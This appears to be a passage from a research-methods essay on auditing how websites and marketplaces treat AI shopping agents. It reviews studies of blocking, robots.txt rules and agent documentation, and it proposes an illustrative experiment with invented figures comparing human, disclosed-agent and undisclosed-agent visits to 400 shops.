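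Since 2025, researchers have also run large tests of shops and other websites. The audit by Chen and colleagues, which found that many sites refuse visitors with AI names, made 354,204 requests in its main round. Its most useful contribution to method is a check against false alarms, which occur because headlines and advertisements change constantly. When the researchers compared two visits by the same ordinary browser, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat the visits differently. After they allowed for each page's normal variation, the figure fell to 0.9%. Their method also found 97% of the changes they planted in test pages. The method covers only text, however, and can miss a changed price.

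*Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchants' sites with a simple program and an automated browser, both of which identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 18.9% of the sites. The share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of travel sites, although there were only 35 travel sites. In a detailed study of four large merchants, three refused to let self-identified software read the pages with offers, but an AI assistant in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read those pages at all three.

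De Valois-Franklin and colleagues deliberately sent no automated visitor that hid what it was, so their study can't show whether the software lost access because it disclosed that it was automated. The sites may have objected to the label, to any automation, or to the network the requests came from.

Researchers can also learn from comparing published rules with behaviour. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) looked at reputable news sites that actively blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers. Only 47% of them also excluded both crawlers in robots.txt, so reading only those files would have missed about half of the blocking.

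Reading documents is still the best way to find rules that are missing. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) compared 15 platforms that list products, jobs or rentals, and found no rule against listings written to manipulate agents. The researchers had an AI model read the policies, which makes large comparisons easier, but the model's readings need checking. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues used fixed rules to judge merchants' terms automatically, and an AI model that reviewed 192 of those judgements agreed with only 62% of them.

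### Change over time, and platforms outside the United States

The 2022 study describes platforms in 2020 and 2021 but does not examine how their governance had changed. To track changes, researchers need dated copies of the rules and a fixed set of questions. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), two researchers independently analysed AI providers' terms and recorded each document's date and when they last accessed it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) provides a baseline for robots.txt files. It covers 569 startup websites whose rules could be determined on October 7. Only 17.9% of them named at least one of 14 AI crawlers, and three blocked an AI search crawler. Repeating the count next October would show whether startups are becoming stricter.

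*The AI Agent Index*, first published by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), documents the agents themselves. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 products, or 1,350 entries in all. Seven researchers divided the work by subject, and at least one other person checked each entry. They found no public information for 227 entries. The gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI.

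The index has some of the same limits as the 2022 study. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved. They distinguish "none found" from "none", because a company may have a safeguard it has not published. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The new edition also covers fewer products in more depth and uses different criteria, so most differences between the two editions can't be read as trends. Future editions should keep a core of identical questions, even if better ones become available.

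How often researchers need to repeat a test depends on what they measure. When Chen and colleagues revisited the sites after four or five days, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues repeated 21,120 checks after one day, and 1.5% gave a different result. Weekly audits would probably waste effort, but an annual audit could miss important changes, since Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after it launched. A sensible compromise would be to test every few months and again whenever a large platform changes its terms.

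Most of the platforms in the 2022 study were American. Makhortykh and colleagues suspected that Western platforms differed from others, and that business-oriented platforms differed from less commercial ones. Nine platforms were too few to separate the effect of region from that of commercial orientation. A better sample would include commercial and community-run platforms from several regions. A new study would also need researchers who know the platforms' languages, because the original team left out WeChat and other services it could not adequately assess.

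*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) offers a small model for this. It compares three Western and three Chinese services that provide romantic AI companions, and looks for contradictions between each service's privacy policy and its terms. The AI Agent Index includes five products from companies incorporated in China, and native speakers checked the Chinese coverage. Neither project tested how non-Western platforms treat visiting agents.

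### Developers' experience and a register of mismatches

Makhortykh and colleagues had trouble finding out what bot developers did in practice. Most of the nine platforms had no developer forum, and discussions elsewhere were often narrow and technical. Interviews would help, provided researchers spoke not only to developers with a grievance but also to developers who have never been penalized and the platform staff who decide on penalties. Researchers should ask to see the original notices and logs, because people on both sides may misremember a dispute. Developers who admit to evading a block could lose their accounts, so they would need confidentiality. Companies may be harder to persuade to take part, judging by the few substantive replies to the AI Agent Index.

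The 2022 study also proposed a public platform for documenting mismatches between rules and enforcement, which could support lawsuits or better legislation. If a marketplace blocked the pump agent despite a published rule that admitted it, an entry might contain:

- a dated copy of the rule;
- the agent's version, its task and how it identified itself;
- what the marketplace did and the reason it gave;
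- the result when somebody else repeated the task;
- the marketplace's reply.

Such a register would not show how common mismatches are, because angry developers would report many cases and shoppers who never noticed a block would report none. The register would be more useful for finding problems that an audit could then measure on a random sample. It could also damage a shop's reputation over a temporary fault. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues left their merchants unnamed because each result rested on a single observation. The register's operators should require a second observation on another day before naming a shop, and give the shop time to respond.

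### The same pump from 400 shops

A study that compared a person, a disclosed agent and an undisclosed agent could show whether sites treat customers' agents unequally. It might work like this:

1. Researchers draw 400 shops at random from a list of those that sell one particular pump.
2. Three visitors go to each shop: a volunteer, an agent that identifies itself, and the same agent under an ordinary browser's name. They use the same delivery address and region, have no purchase history, and arrive in random order a few minutes apart.
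3. Each visitor tries to reach the last page before payment, records the total price and empties the basket.
4. Both agents repeat the visit later that day and again a week later.

The study needs human visitors for comparison because sites sometimes turn people away too. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared visits to the same pages and found refusal rates of 3.0% for people, 3.5% for browsing agents and 4.3% to 7.8% for other crawlers. All the visitors have to connect from the same location because shops change prices by country. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested 330 merchants from Ontario, 30 showed their simple program a price in Canadian dollars or pounds. The visitors also have to reach the checkout, since the public pages made the full cost clear for only 18 of those merchants. Putting an item in a basket can reserve scarce stock, so the researchers should choose a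 common pump.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first round gave these results:

| Result (invented) | Person | Undisclosed agent | Disclosed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the last page | 380 (95%) | 340 (85%) | 260 (65%) |
| Blocked by the shop | 8 (2%) | 20 (5%) | 104 (26%) |
| Failed for another reason | 12 (3%) | 40 (10%) | 36 (9%) |

The disclosed agent's task completion rate was 30 percentage points lower than the person's, but the shops caused only part of that gap. The undisclosed agent's rate was 10 points lower than the person's, with three points due to blocking and seven to failures such as getting lost in a menu. The other 20 points are the difference between the disclosed and undisclosed agents, which are identical except for what they disclose.

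To test whether disclosure caused the extra blocking, the researchers would look at the shops that blocked only one of the two agents. Suppose 14 shops blocked both agents, 90 blocked only the disclosed one, and 6 blocked only the undisclosed one. If disclosure made no difference, the 96 shops that blocked only one agent should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. The probability of a split as uneven as 90 to 6 would then be far below one in a billion.

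The researchers would count a shop as treating the disclosed agent unequally if it did so again a week later. Suppose 85 of the 90 shops did. That would show unequal treatment, but not that it was unfair, because some shops may distrust a name that anyone can copy. The researchers could then try a version of the agent that signs its requests, which would let shops verify its provider. If 55 of the 85 shops admitted this version, those 55 were probably guarding against impostors. The researchers should ask the other 30 why they refused it, and test whether they admit the shops' own agents.

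Researchers would have to compare prices separately, using only the shops where all three visitors reached the last page. Suppose there were 250 such shops. When the undisclosed agent repeated its visit, the price had risen at five shops and fallen at five, which gives a rough measure of normal variation. The disclosed agent's price was $4 higher than the undisclosed agent's at 30 shops and $4 lower at five. About 25 more shops charged the disclosed agent extra than normal variation would explain, even though the average difference across all 250 was only 40 cents. Repeat visits could show which shops they were.

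A shop may create such a difference unintentionally. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses Princeton Review, a tutoring company whose online prices ranged from $6,600 to $8,400 depending on the customer's area. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be offered higher prices, although the company probably did not set out to discriminate. A shop might similarly disadvantage identified agents by accident if it shows a discount in a pop-up window that never opens for them. The researchers should report the higher price whether or not the shop intended it, but the remedy for an accident would be to fix the fault rather than penalize the shop.

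### What stands in the way

This study needs an undisclosed agent, which would break terms like Amazon's. A researcher who invents a customer may also break a rule against false accounts, and a volunteer who lends a real account may lose it. The AI model's developer has its own terms too. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of five AI developers and examines what they mean for researchers and ordinary users.

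Researchers also face a legal risk. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity, a researcher who runs an agent on a laptop would be the site's visitor, and the platform could sue them for breach of contract. Fear of lawsuits has already held back research on the platform X.

A law could protect audits that meet reasonable conditions. Chen and colleagues sent each site at most one request every two seconds, never logged in or solved a challenge, and promised to notify affected sites at least 90 days before releasing the results. Those limits would suit a study of public pages, but a study of accounts and checkouts would need more freedom, perhaps with approval from an ethics board and a rule against collecting other customers' data.

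Agents also change faster than academic studies appear. The 2025 AI Agent Index stops at December 31, 2025, before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots. If a new version of an agent completes more purchases, either the agent or the shops may have improved. To tell which, researchers could send both the newest agent and an unchanged simple program to the same shops each time. They should also record the agent's version and settings, since its provider can update the agent during the study.

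Researchers testing a platform from outside cannot learn how many real customers it has blocked, or why, however good their tests are. Bodo and colleagues compare personalised media with banking, another opaque industry, where disclosure laws, stress tests and independent audits have given the public some oversight. For agents, the most useful records would be the number of blocks for each stated reason, the number of successful appeals, and how often the platform applied the same rule to its own agent.

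The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but only to study systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do about them. Those risks include harm to consumer protection. To get a marketplace's data on blocking customers' agents, researchers would therefore have to argue that the blocking harms consumers, which the marketplace would probably dispute.
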